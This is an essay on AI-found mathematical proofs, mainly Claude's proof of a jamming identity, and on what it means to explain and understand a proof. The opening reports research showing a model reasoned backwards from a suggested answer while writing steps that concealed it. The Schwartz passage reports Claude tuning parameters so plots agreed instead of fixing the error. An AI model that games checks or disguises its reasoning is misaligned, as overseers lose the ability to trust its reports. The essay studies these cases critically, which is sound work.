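Research on language models gives good reason for caution about their accounts of their own reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its explanation resembled what people write about addition and did not match the computation.

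In another experiment, the same researchers gave the model a calculation it could not do, along with a suggested answer. The model chose an intermediate value that would lead to that answer, then presented the steps as an ordinary forward calculation. So language models can reason backwards from a target, and their written work can conceal it. In the jamming case, the model's account openly describes working backwards, and is perhaps slightly more credible because this is the less flattering story.

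In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. In the reasoning written before the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. An explanation written after the answer is further removed from the computation, so there is little reason to trust it more.

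These experiments used older models and mostly short questions. In a long derivation, however, a model usually has to write out intermediate results to use them, and those written steps are better evidence of how it reasoned than a later summary. An experiment could also test Claude's account by leaving the identity and the condition D = 2N out of the prompts. If the model did work backwards from them, it should find f(1 − f) much less often without them. Until someone tries this, the account is a reasonable hypothesis about how the model found the step. The proof does not depend on the account, since a reader can check the algebra without knowing where the test function came from.

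### Other divisions of labour

Zamponi's next project with AI, on random sequential addition, has gone differently. This procedure places spheres one at a time at random positions, without overlaps, until no more fit. The spheres never move once placed, whereas in jamming the particles keep rearranging until the whole system locks. Zamponi studies the higher-dimensional version, which uses hyperspheres instead of spheres and is relevant to designing error-correcting codes.

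He told Live Science that here the AI has greatly sped up writing and optimising code, but that he has "had to provide the vast majority of the conceptual ideas". He concluded that human guidance is still indispensable, "at least in this case".

The same physicist worked on both projects, so a difference in expertise between users can't explain the change in the division of labour. It probably has to do with the problem. The jamming identity was an exact statement about equations already written down, with a numerical answer to check against, and the missing piece was a manipulation of those equations. A model has much less to work with when it is still unclear what to calculate. This is an inference from two cases, and the only evidence for the second is Zamponi's own description.

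Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, supervised Claude much more closely. In *Vibe physics* (2026), an essay for Anthropic, he describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation without editing any files himself. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. Near one value of this number, the usual approximation fails, and physicists correct it by summing an infinite series of large terms.

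Schwartz chose the problem and knew in advance what kind of method would solve it. Claude did the algebra, programming and writing, and went through more than 110 drafts in two weeks. Schwartz estimated that such a project would normally take about a year. He found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the underlying mistake. He also found that a central formula was wrong. He judged expertise in the field essential for catching such errors.

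In Schwartz's project, Claude carried out a human plan. In the jamming proof, Claude also supplied the main idea. The physicists' largest contribution after setting the problem was to notice where the argument failed and, according to 36Kr, to suggest a way round the failure. Their checking was also easier than Schwartz's, because the jamming argument is a few pages of algebra that a reader can follow line by line. Schwartz had to know roughly what the right formula should look like before he could see that Claude's was wrong.

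## The claim that AI proves and the mathematician explains

Claude found the central step of the proof, so the first half of the headline in Il Foglio is roughly right. Whether the second half, that the mathematician explains, is also right depends on what "explain" means. Enrico Bucci begins his column by asking why a language model can find new mathematics at all, and the second half of the headline goes beyond that question.

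### Bucci's argument

Bucci begins by explaining that a language model continues a sequence of symbols in a probable way, using regularities it absorbed during training. Continuing ordinary prose produces a plausible sentence or story, while continuing mathematics may produce a change of variable, an intermediate lemma or a choice of test function, the kind of step that settled the jamming problem. Bucci adds that models have been trained on millions of examples of mathematical reasoning. When a new problem resembles familiar ones, a model can therefore propose a plausible step that nobody has tried on it.

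Mathematicians can make a plausible mathematical text more rigorous in stages, whereas most plausible text stays merely plausible. They state an idea informally, make it technical, translate it into a formal language and have a computer check every line. According to Bucci, the strength of language models is producing statements under such constraints. The prompt and its definitions constrain the model from the start, the steps must then be consistent with one another, and computer checking is the strictest constraint.

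He concludes that language models suit the exploratory phase of mathematics. A model working on a proof only has to manipulate statements in a setting that is already highly structured, without perceiving the outside world, measuring anything or testing a prediction by experiment.

These premises do not imply that explaining should be left to people. If anything, Bucci combines proof and explanation when he describes the open problem as the lack of a proof of *why* the identity had to be true. Zamponi's request to Claude, "can you prove why?", also combines them. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the contrast between proving and explaining may not be Bucci's own.

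Bucci's account of how models produce text is accurate, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make steps probable that few people would write, so "probable" no longer means "typical of human mathematics". Current models also write out long workings before they answer, so a probable continuation can include a failed attempt and its correction. Bucci's premise is still true, but it explains less than it seems to, because any ability a language model has will show up as a probable continuation.

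In *Algoritmo a chi?*, Contucci objects to calling chatbots "just an algorithm", which he compares to calling an engine just a set of levers. He draws on the history of thermodynamics and Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* to argue that understanding large language models requires new concepts. Bucci's premise is milder than the view Contucci attacks, so the objection does not refute it. But the objection is a good reason not to infer what a model can or cannot explain from its mechanism alone.

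The part about resemblance to familiar problems fits the jamming case well. Zamponi told Live Science that Claude gave the physicists "instant access to a vast repository of mathematical training" outside their usual domain. Test functions are a standard part of such training.

The proof went through only some of Bucci's stages of hardening. Two physicists checked it by reading, and the preprint reports no formal verification. In the last stage, a proof checker would have rejected Claude's argument with the sign error, which was plausible but wrong. Another column by Bucci, published in Il Foglio on 14 October 2026, also involved a sign error: OpenAI had withdrawn three of 722 mathematical manuscripts from a public repository after a day. According to the summary printed above the column, the word "proved" should be used with caution, even when a computer certifies the proof, as long as OpenAI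 produces theorems faster than the world can read them. A computer check settles whether the steps follow, but somebody still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the intended theorem. For the jamming identity, that would include confirming that the equations are those of the 2014 theory.

Besides exploring, Claude drafted and corrected the proof. The exploration included a numerical test of the identity, which was close to an experiment.

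### Three meanings of "explain"

Explaining the identity can mean showing why it is true, making the proof readable or saying why the result matters. A person can do one of these without doing the others. For example, a good editor can make a proof readable without adding any reason why the result is true, and a journalist can say why a theorem matters without having read the proof.

Most of the explanation of why the identity is true came from Claude. Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" belonged to the AI, and that Claude had shown them a solution that was "right there in front of us". The physicists contributed the marginal-stability condition from 2014 and, according to 36Kr, the return to the flow equation. Lee gives them a larger part, saying that Claude's first proof had a lot of errors but pointed in the right direction, and that the two physicists pursued the idea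 until they reached a simple solution. Lee's account is hard to reconcile with the physicists' own statement that the model corrected the early version by itself.

Claude and the physicists shared the work of making the proof readable. Claude wrote the draft, and Parisi and Zamponi edited and cut it. Cutting helps a reader find the main line of an argument, though it can also remove the motive for a step. The published version sets out the whole strategy before the first lemma. It also includes the subsection on the failed argument for the lower bound, which the proof does not need but which answers a question many readers would ask. The paper does not mark which sentences began as Claude's, but readers can compare it with the transcript.

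It was the physicists who explained why the result matters. They knew before they consulted Claude that the identity would connect their theory to Wyart's, and Zamponi told Physics World that the two starting points lead to the same physical laws. He also described jamming as one of a larger family called constraint satisfaction problems. In jamming, the variables are the positions of the spheres, and the constraint is that they cannot overlap. In a neural network, the variables are the strengths of the connections, and the constraints are the memories or classifications to be learned.

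Human explanations of this kind can also be wrong. Zamponi described the infinite-dimensional theory to Physics World as abstract but "mathematically rigorous", and contrasted it with Wyart's, which relies on some assumptions. His own paper is more careful about the theory's assumptions.

So the headline is right about significance, half right about readability, and mostly wrong about the reason the identity holds. The last judgement assumes that the proof explains why the identity holds, which some correct proofs do not do.

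### What makes a proof explanatory

On a calculator keypad, the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Typing any row, column or diagonal in either direction, and then the same three digits in reverse, gives a six-digit number such as 123321, 258852 or 159951. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37.

One way to prove this is to do sixteen divisions. That leaves no doubt about the fact, but the fact still looks like an accident. Another way is to notice that the three digits are always equally spaced, so that they have the form m, m + d, m + 2d. The six-digit number is then

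111111m + 12210d = 1221(91m + 10d),

and 1221 is 33 × 37. This proof also reveals that the keypad has little to do with it. The digits 1, 3 and 5 do not lie in a line on the keypad, but they are equally spaced, and 135531 is divisible by 37 too.

Philosophers call the second kind of proof explanatory because it shows why a result holds as well as that it holds. They disagree about what makes a proof do this. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes the subject of the theorem from other things of its kind. A reader must be able to see that the result depends on this property, and how the result changes when the property does. In the keypad case, the property is equal spacing. Changing the 2s in 123321 to 3s gives 133331, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 37, and the algebra can be used to predict this remainder.

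Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that to explain is to unify. On his account, a proof explains if it follows one of a small set of strict argument patterns from which people can derive much of what they accept. A single line of algebra explains better by this standard than sixteen separate divisions.

Marc Lange, who uses the keypad numbers as an example, thinks it makes sense to ask whether a proof explains a theorem only if some feature of the theorem stands out. In his example, the striking feature is that all sixteen numbers behave alike. A proof explains this only if it treats them alike, by using something they have in common. If no such proof existed, the pattern would be a mathematical coincidence.

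In a 1987 reply to Steiner, Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself, independently of the question someone wants answered. Their doubt is relevant to the jamming identity because people have asked at least two questions about it: why a and b add up to exactly 1, and why two such different theories agree.

### Does the jamming proof explain the identity?

Before 2026, the evidence for a + b = 1 resembled the sixteen divisions: it was convincing but gave no reason.

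The algebraic core of the proof does well by Steiner's standard, because it also covers the cases where the identity fails. As long as K is not zero, the relation c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K can take the form

a + b = 1 − c(D − 2N)/K.

The last term is zero under marginal stability and otherwise gives the error, so a reader can see what the identity depends on and what replaces it when that condition fails. This is very close to what Steiner asked for.

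Parisi and Zamponi put more emphasis on another property, θ² = θ. Varying it does break the proof. If the step on the force side had some other height s, a term c s(1 − s) would remain in the equation for f. The product f(1 − f) would then no longer decay to zero on that side, and the integrals would diverge. But the perceptron version does not use θ² = θ, so the result cannot depend on it in general.

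The two versions share a less visible property, which is that 0 and 1 are rest states of f. If f has either value everywhere, it stays there. The term that could move f away from a constant value is quadratic in f, and a quadratic that is zero at 0 and at 1 must be a multiple of f(1 − f). For hard spheres, both values are rest states because θ² = θ.

Kitcher's standard also favours the proof, though less strongly. The same test function works for spheres and the perceptron, and one stability condition yields both of Wyart's relations. The positivity step uses an argument that mathematicians also apply to spreading populations. However, the instruction to multiply an equation by something and integrate is too loose to be a pattern in Kitcher's sense, because it fits almost any differential equation. The instruction to multiply by f(1 − f), with f built from the curvature of the interaction,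 is strict enough but so far covers only two models.

Judging proofs by how much they unify is also open to a general objection. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu pointed out in 2008 that a single mechanical procedure can decide every elementary statement about the real numbers. Few methods could be more uniform, but mathematicians in the field look for other proofs because they learn so little from the procedure's output. A technique that Claude can try on any equation with almost no effort might have the same problem. The objection does not apply to the jamming proof, because the proof is short and connects the exponents to a condition with a physical meaning.

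On Lange's account, the verdict is mixed. The two theories agree on Wyart's relations, which now have two derivations with no intermediate step in common. Nothing in the new proof corresponds to the opening of a contact, so it does not explain why a hierarchy on the edge of instability should go with a packing whose weakest contacts are only just stable. In Lange's terms, the agreement still looks partly like a coincidence, although it is now proven. A derivation in the other direction, from mechanical stability to the hierarchy, might supply the common reason.

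The published proof is weakest at explaining the other striking feature, the exact value of 1. The value appears after two cancellations that Parisi and Zamponi call "non-trivial but explicit". A reader can confirm that the terms cancel, but the calculation gives no reason to expect them to.

### "Something deeper"

The two physicists end their paper by asking why they had not seen the proof themselves. They answer that it is "difficult to say", but that they "were looking for something deeper", the direct relationship between p₁ and J.

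A formula for p₁ in terms of J would have given a by substitution, just as substituting p = sin t into the simpler equation p″ = −λp gives λ = 1. The physicists reasonably hoped for such a formula, because exact numbers often come from exact solutions. But they wanted to know much more than the identity required, since a test function leaves p₁ unknown.

They were partly right about a direct relationship, however. The equations are directly related, though the functions are not, and this relationship accounts for the cancellations. The full theory has one flow equation for the softened interaction and another for the distribution P. Suppose the interaction changes very slightly at one level of the hierarchy, with the spheres' movement at each level held fixed. The equation for how that small change affects other levels is the transpose of the equation for P, which means integration by parts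 turns one into the other. This is why the same expression w appears in both equations for the strip, and why a test function built from f removes it.

Specialists in replica theory know this pairing well, and the paper uses the transpose as a technique. But it does not use the pairing to say why the identity holds, although it contains every equation needed to do so. Define

G = ∫ e^h P F(1 − F) dh,

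where F is the extension of f to the whole hierarchy. The product F(1 − F) is zero wherever F is 0 or 1. G therefore measures how much of the distribution lies in the borderline region, between clear contact and clear separation. The two flow equations, with integration by parts, give

dG/dy = (γ̇/γ) G + γ̇ [(1/y) ∫ e^h P (F′)² dh − (2/γ) ∫ e^h P F²(1 − F) dh].

As in the positivity step, γ encodes the spheres' movement and γ̇ is the rate of change of γ. Marginal stability at every level makes the square bracket zero. Inside the strip, this is the condition D = 2N. The equation then reduces to dG/dy = (γ̇/γ)G, so G stays proportional to γ.

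The identity follows from measuring G in two ways. Near jamming, γ shrinks as y^(−c), so G must do the same. But the borderline region is the strip around h = 0, whose height is of order y^a and whose width is of order y^(−b). Height times width gives a weight of order y^(a−b). The two powers have to agree:

a − b = −c.

Since 2b = 1 + c, this is a + b = 1.

The argument rearranges the 2026 proof and has the same premises, including the stability condition. It still needs K to be nonzero, because a weight that is zero at leading order does not determine the power of y. The positivity step guarantees that K is nonzero. This version, however, makes the reason for the result much easier to see. The borderline region shrinks at the same rate as the spheres' room to move, which relates its height and width to c. The 1 comes from the older relation 2b = 1 + c, which expresses the balance between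 spreading and drifting inside the strip.

By Lange's standard, this version explains the exact value and the published one hardly does, although they use the same algebra. That counts against the division of labour the headline suggests, in which a machine supplies a finished proof and a mathematician then adds the explanation. In the jamming case, much of the explanation came with Claude's choice of test function, and some was still missing from the text after the physicists edited it.

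### Explanations written by a model

OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a 2026 collection of notes, is a counterexample to the claim that a laboratory needs people to explain its models' proofs. Its twelve chapters recount the reasoning behind proofs on subjects including sphere packing, error-correcting codes, quantum games and the theory of networks.

An AI model wrote the notes, according to the abstract, which does not name the model or mention a human author or editor. The model read the finished papers and the original chains of thought, the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer. From these it reconstructed which ideas led to progress, which approaches failed and how the final argument developed. One stated aim is to clarify "why the successful arguments work", which the headline in Il Foglio describes as the mathematician's task.

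The opening chapter is about packing spheres as densely as possible in high dimensions, rather than jamming them. Mathematicians can bound the density of a packing with an auxiliary function. This function must not be positive beyond the minimum distance between the spheres' centres, and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves, must never be negative. The chapter concerns how good a bound the best such function can give.

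The first step turns this into a question about another function, g, which equals minus its own Fourier transform and is never negative outside a ball of radius R. The positive and negative parts of g have equal mass, and the negative part lies entirely inside the ball. A lower limit on R then gives a lower limit on the best bound. An early argument used a comparison of two overall measures of the size of g to show that R must be at least about 0.28√d in d dimensions. The correct figure is about 0.32√d.

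The chapter then explains why no refinement of this approach could have closed the gap. The approach would have needed a stronger inequality between the two measures, which explicit examples rule out. The problem is entirely about where the negative mass is, which the successful argument tracks and an overall measure of size does not. By Steiner's standard this is a good explanation, because it identifies the property on which the result depends and describes what goes wrong without it.

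Most of the other chapters also discuss failed routes, and one section is titled "A long and useful failed route". Parisi and Zamponi give the subject a single paragraph, but it tells readers two things they could not have worked out from the finished proof: what two experts had expected to find and why they did not try the simple calculation.

OpenAI's notes are less readable, at least for outsiders. The abstract describes a "readable, high-level narrative", but readers need to know Fourier analysis and Poisson summation from the first page. The notes explain why results matter mostly in mathematical terms. The chapter on sphere packing goes straight to the method, and a later section on why a result matters compares one algebraic formula with another.

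The notes also contain two kinds of claim that need different checks. A specialist can judge from the page whether a chapter gives the right reason for a theorem, but only someone with the original chains of thought can check whether it gives the right history. The model that wrote the notes had that record, so it was better placed to describe its method than a model working from memory. But it had to condense a long record into a story, which can easily make a search look more purposeful than it was.

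Parisi and Zamponi published their conversation with the AI. Zamponi told Physics World that when an AI sparks a genuinely new idea, its "thought processes" should be public. The transcript gives readers the evidence without the narrative that OpenAI's notes provide. With the transcript public, a fairer test is possible than either document provides alone. Someone could give a model the transcript and the paper, ask it why a + b = 1, and have specialists compare its answer with the physicists' answer without knowing which was which.

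## Understanding a proof

Explanatory quality is a property of a proof, while understanding belongs to whoever reads or finds it, whether a person, a community of specialists or perhaps a machine. Anyone who can divide can fully understand the sixteen divisions that show the keypad numbers to be multiples of 37 without knowing why the pattern holds. The argument about the shrinking borderline region gives a good reason for a + b = 1, but a reader who has never encountered differential equations will not understand it.

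### Four levels of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a proof may mean any of these:

- trusting it: having good reason to believe it is correct without having followed it;
- checking it: confirming that each line follows from the ones before;
- grasping its plan: knowing what each part is for, and being able to rebuild the argument from an outline;
- adapting it: changing it to fit another problem, or predicting where it would break down.

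In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes how he checks a promising AI argument. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. The models' objections save him time, but their agreement does not show that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

A reader can verify every line of a proof without grasping its plan. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, contrasts "official math", a system of deduction in which every step is valid or invalid, with "secret math", the human intuitions that let mathematicians find their way around that system. The plan belongs to secret math, while a computer can do all the checking that official math requires.

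In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. One person can understand a single idea in many ways. Thurston lists seven ways of thinking about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. They are nearly equivalent logically, but they suggest different next steps.

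He also treated understanding as something a community has or lacks. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He published the proofs, but his papers conveyed little of how he thought, and the understanding did not spread. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, which they thought he was finishing off. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into giving others the background they needed.

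Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters in practice because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. So nobody can simply ask mathematicians for answers and leave the understanding to them.

Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the idea easier to test in *Understanding Proofs* (2008), where he proposed describing understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can, for example, fill in details for a sceptic, give an overview, pick out the key steps, restate the argument in other terms, and identify where it uses each assumption.

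A good question to ask about the jamming proof is where it uses b = (1 + c)/2. One answer is that this value makes f(1 − f) appear. Increasing b by a small amount ε would add a term −2εf to the equation for f on the gap side and 2ε(1 − f) on the force side. The constant values 0 and 1 would then no longer both be rest states, and the test function would lose its special role.

Adapting a proof requires more understanding. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that research on software may help mathematicians with this, since proofs and programs have a deep formal connection. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, he studied what programmers said aloud while maintaining code. Maintenance is revealing because programmers need to understand a program to change it safely, though anyone can run it without understanding it.

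The positivity step is an example of a successful change. Parisi and Zamponi mention a "probabilistic interpretation" that keeps f between 0 and 1, but they don't spell it out. Henry McKean's work on the Fisher-KPP equation in the 1970s supplies one. In it, a particle starts at position h, moves at random with a drift set by the F′ term, and occasionally splits in two, after which each copy does the same. F is the probability that at least one descendant ends on the force side. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the bounds need no further argument.

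The same picture can be used to prove the monotonicity that the two physicists assert without proof. Because the splitting rate does not depend on position, two such particles can start at different positions but receive the same random pushes and split at the same times. The particle that starts nearer the gap side then stays on that side of the other, as do its descendants relative to their counterparts, so it is less likely to have a descendant on the force side. F therefore never increases as h increases. If F settles into f inside the strip, as the original proof also assumes, then f goes monotonically from 1 to 0.

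### Zamponi, Parisi and a reader of the algebra

Zamponi told Live Science that he was on an aeroplane when he read Claude's file and recognised the core idea. So he understood the plan of the proof before he had finished checking each line, and he was right about it, although some lines contained errors.

He could probably do this because he had known the condition D = 2N since 2014 and recognised what the leftover integrals meant. A newcomer would have missed their meaning. Recognition doesn't replace checking, however, since the argument with the sign error also had a familiar form.

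Parisi's reported contribution is better evidence of understanding than a feeling of recognition. If he proposed going back to the flow equation, he knew what the positivity step had to establish, why the strip equation could not establish it, and where else to look. Repairing an argument like this comes close to adapting it. Each physicist may have understood some parts of the proof better than others. Zamponi's next project, on randomly placed spheres, again involves working with an AI model but does not reuse the test function, so it is no evidence of how far he could carry the method.

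A reader who knows calculus and checks only the algebraic core has to trust the 2014 theory for the claim that D = 2N. This reader can see that multiplying by f(1 − f) works, but can't explain why anyone would try it. The reader knows that the relation follows from the equations, which five experts did not know in 2014, but understands far less than they did about what the relation means.

### Understanding a proof someone else found

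Parisi and Zamponi now understand a proof whose main idea neither of them had. There is a serious case that such understanding is inferior to a discoverer's, because the person who finds a proof knows why this route worked and others did not, and a finished proof leaves most of that out. Someone who found f(1 − f) by asking which function would leave a constant in front of D knows how to look for its counterpart when the equation changes, but being shown the function does not teach that method. Students have the same problem when they follow a lecture easily but cannot do the exercises.

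A record of the search can narrow this gap, which is one reason the jamming transcript is valuable. Such records are not standard. *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a model's chain of thought for only 10 of the 719 manuscripts in its October collection.

On the other side of the argument, nearly everything any mathematician understands was discovered by someone else. Later readers often understand a result better than its discoverer did. Newton and Leibniz used calculus without a clear definition of a limit, which first-year students now learn. Finding a proof also does not require understanding it clearly. In *Even more on AI and math*, the researcher who had posed an open problem describes an AI's solution as well written on the surface but short on intuition. The researcher says it read like the work of someone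 who had "powered through" where most people would have looked for a simpler route.

The second case seems right about what understanding is. Understanding a proof consists of what someone can do with it now, so two people with the same abilities understand it equally well, regardless of how they gained them. The first case is right that readers usually start with fewer of those abilities and have to work for the rest.

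Parisi and Zamponi came to the proof knowing more than most readers. They had tried and failed to find one themselves, and in 2017 they had written with Franz and others that a proof directly from the equations must in principle be possible. They knew roughly where to look but had no reason to try a function of f. The only stated reason comes from Claude's own account of its method, which may not be accurate.

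### Did Claude understand the proof?

Zamponi thinks it does not matter whether Claude matched patterns from the literature or did something closer to creative work. He told Live Science that he and Parisi "could not see the path forward, and Claude did". This shows that Claude was useful. The abilities Avigad associates with understanding allow a more specific answer about whether Claude understood the proof, because an observer can look for them without first deciding whether a machine has experiences.

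Claude's choice of a useful test function is some evidence that it understood the proof. Nobody had tried that function on these equations, so Claude cannot have just copied the step from an earlier proof. The evidence is weaker if Claude tried many functions and kept the one that worked, though mathematicians do that too.

Claude presented a false argument for f ≥ 0 as valid, which counts against its having understood the proof, at least where checking is concerned. A writer guided by resemblance to the correct argument for f ≤ 1 would make that mistake, but so would a tired physicist. The numerical work could not have exposed the error, because the conclusion was true and the computed f does stay above zero.

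How much the correction shows about Claude's understanding depends on what Claude was told. Changing a sign after a user says it is wrong requires very little understanding. 36Kr reports that Claude turned Parisi's suggestion into a finished positivity step, which requires much more. A student who did this after one hint would get most of the credit for the exercise.

Reusing the proof's ideas elsewhere would be the best evidence of understanding, but the published record of the jamming work includes no such reuse. It is also unclear what would be doing the understanding. A language model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so a fresh copy of Claude does not remember the proof unless someone supplies it, though a later model could be trained on it. Any understanding the conversation produced was available only within that conversation and to its readers.

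A simple test would be to give a model the proof, change one term, and ask what still follows. Suppose the growth term in the equation for f were cf²(1 − f) instead of cf(1 − f). The terms in w would still cancel, because they do so for any growth term. But the calculation would produce a new integral, ∫ p₁ f³(1 − f) dt, which the condition D = 2N does not remove, so a + b = 1 would no longer follow. A model that predicted and explained this would show that it could adapt the proof. The same question would show whether a physicist understands the plan of the proof or has only checked each line.

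Some sceptics would not accept any such test. In spring 2026 a group of Italian academics published an open letter, *Una visione realistica dell’Intelligenza Artificiale* ("A realistic view of artificial intelligence"). Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, was one of its promoters. The group writes that when generative systems seem to reason, they are combining patterns learned from data, and that they have neither direct access to the world nor independent means of verification. In the group's view, these systems do not understand "in the human sense of the term".

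Giuseppe Attardi, another computer scientist, objected on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre at the Politecnico di Torino. He wrote that nobody knows what understanding in the human sense is, so it makes little sense to say that a machine lacks it. He also thought the question was irrelevant, because what matters is whether a system can do the tasks people give it. When Nardelli asked for broad experimental evidence, Attardi pointed to open mathematical problems that models had solved and to an article by the computer scientist Donald Knuth about one that Claude had solved. Nardelli replied that Knuth's article was an opinion.

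The argument continued in the *Una visione realistica dell’Intelligenza Artificiale* thread, where Attardi cited Anthropic's research on translating a model's internal activity into readable text. In one example, a model writing verse had selected a rhyme well before the end of the line. Another member answered that tracing this activity can show how a program computed an output but never why, and that language models do not understand in any way, human or otherwise.

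That answer would also apply to physicists, because a complete record of a physicist's neurons would show how and not why, yet nobody concludes from this that physicists understand nothing. Attardi is right that the letter doesn't define understanding, but some sceptics do. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined it in 2020 as a mapping from language to something outside language, which they argued a system cannot learn from text alone. Nor does a vague definition make the question irrelevant. Parisi and Zamponi needed to know whether they could rely on Claude to notice its own errors, which is a question about understanding in Avigad's sense.

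On that question, the letter's remark about verification is somewhat persuasive, since the physicists had to point out the inconsistencies. Its remark about access to the world is much less so, because Nardelli himself told Attardi that one can understand mathematics from a textual description, as it needs no physical support. He objected only in the case of the rest of science, where claims must be checked against reality. By that distinction, a model could understand the derivation of a + b = 1, but his objection would still apply to the claim that real packings obey the theory.

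In the recorded conversation, Claude showed a grasp of the plan and some ability to extend it after a hint, but it was less reliable at checking. Whether this fully counts as understanding depends on whether understanding consists of such abilities or they are only signs of it. More detail about the jamming proof can't settle that question.

### Proofs that are certain but hard to take in

The jamming proof is short enough for a person to reach all four levels. With other proofs, trust is much easier to reach than the other three. The best-known older example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

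Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. They listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. They then used a computer to show that it can't contain any of them, because whenever a map contains one of the arrangements, a four-colouring of some smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the whole map. So no map needs a fifth colour. A reader can grasp this argument quickly, but nobody can check all the cases by hand.

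The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. A crucial part of this proof relied on a computer run, which he compared to an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them named Simon, whose early proofs they could all follow. Later, Simon's arguments became too long for anyone else to check, and the others began to accept results because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought that appeals to a computer had the same logical form, although people have better grounds for trusting a computer.

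Paul Teller replied the following year that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what makes it a proof. On that view, computers gave people more ways to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Georges Gonthier gave people more reason to trust the theorem in 2005, when he finished verifying it in the proof assistant Coq. His work did little to help people see why four colours are enough. Thurston had attributed the original controversy to their wish to see why, rather than to any real doubt that the theorem was true.

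OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture raises the problem again. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how waves focus. For example, when a spherical wave one hundredth of a unit thick closes in on a point from one unit away, it grows about a hundred times taller at the centre, but only for about a hundredth of the time it took to arrive. Sogge conjectured that focusing is always brief in this way, so a wave's height has a much better bound when averaged over time than at the worst single moment. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

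One of OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean was ready the next day. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation. OpenAI asked outside experts how to organise work on the result and, on their advice, released both the Lean version and the model's own written proof.

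People trusted this proof within a day, but understanding its plan takes longer. The part of the four-colour proof that nobody reads is a routine check of cases that would probably teach a mathematician very little. In the local smoothing proof, the unfamiliar part includes the new equation, which contains the idea. Specialists who relied only on the Lean certificate would miss what is most likely to help them with the next problem.

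Researchers have described this position most clearly for other AI proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses OpenAI's solution to a problem on quantum games, which continues from his own earlier paper. He presumes the proof is correct because a Lean version has been reported, but he expects to need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the decisive point. Letovsky reports a wider concern that OpenAI's proofs do not provide insight. Neither writes specifically about the local smoothing proof, which an expert in wave equations might find easier to follow.

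The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how well people understand the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the November proof by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no person will read through. Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem is also long, at about 13 million lines according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, but number theorists had already studied and taught the underlying proof for three decades.

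Unread proofs did not begin with computers either. Mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in work that fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine describes it as a proof that no human had fully understood. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification and reported finding 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 papers. The formalisation gave everyone better grounds for trusting the proof, but understanding of it is still spread across a small community whose members each know some of the parts.

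A community comes to understand a new proof when somebody explains it. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's October preprints, treats explanation as a duty of whoever proves a theorem and warns that badly explained ideas will not enter the canon. Outsiders can also do the explaining. After one of OpenAI's models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a planar set can be exactly one unit apart, the company announced that external mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it. Along with the local smoothing result, OpenAI released a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logical puzzles. It asked three specialists to lead the work of verifying, studying and explaining the disproof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan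 Paturi, had helped to propose the hypothesis.

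## Authorship and credit

Specialists who check and explain someone else's proof do not normally become its authors. Parisi and Zamponi checked and edited a proof whose main idea came from Claude, and they are its only authors. Journals have good reasons not to list an AI as an author, because authors must answer for the paper, but readers also use the names to learn who had the ideas.

A paper can recognise a contribution in several ways, which carry different duties:

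- **Authorship** is a place in the byline, the list of names under the title. It brings credit and makes the person responsible for the work.
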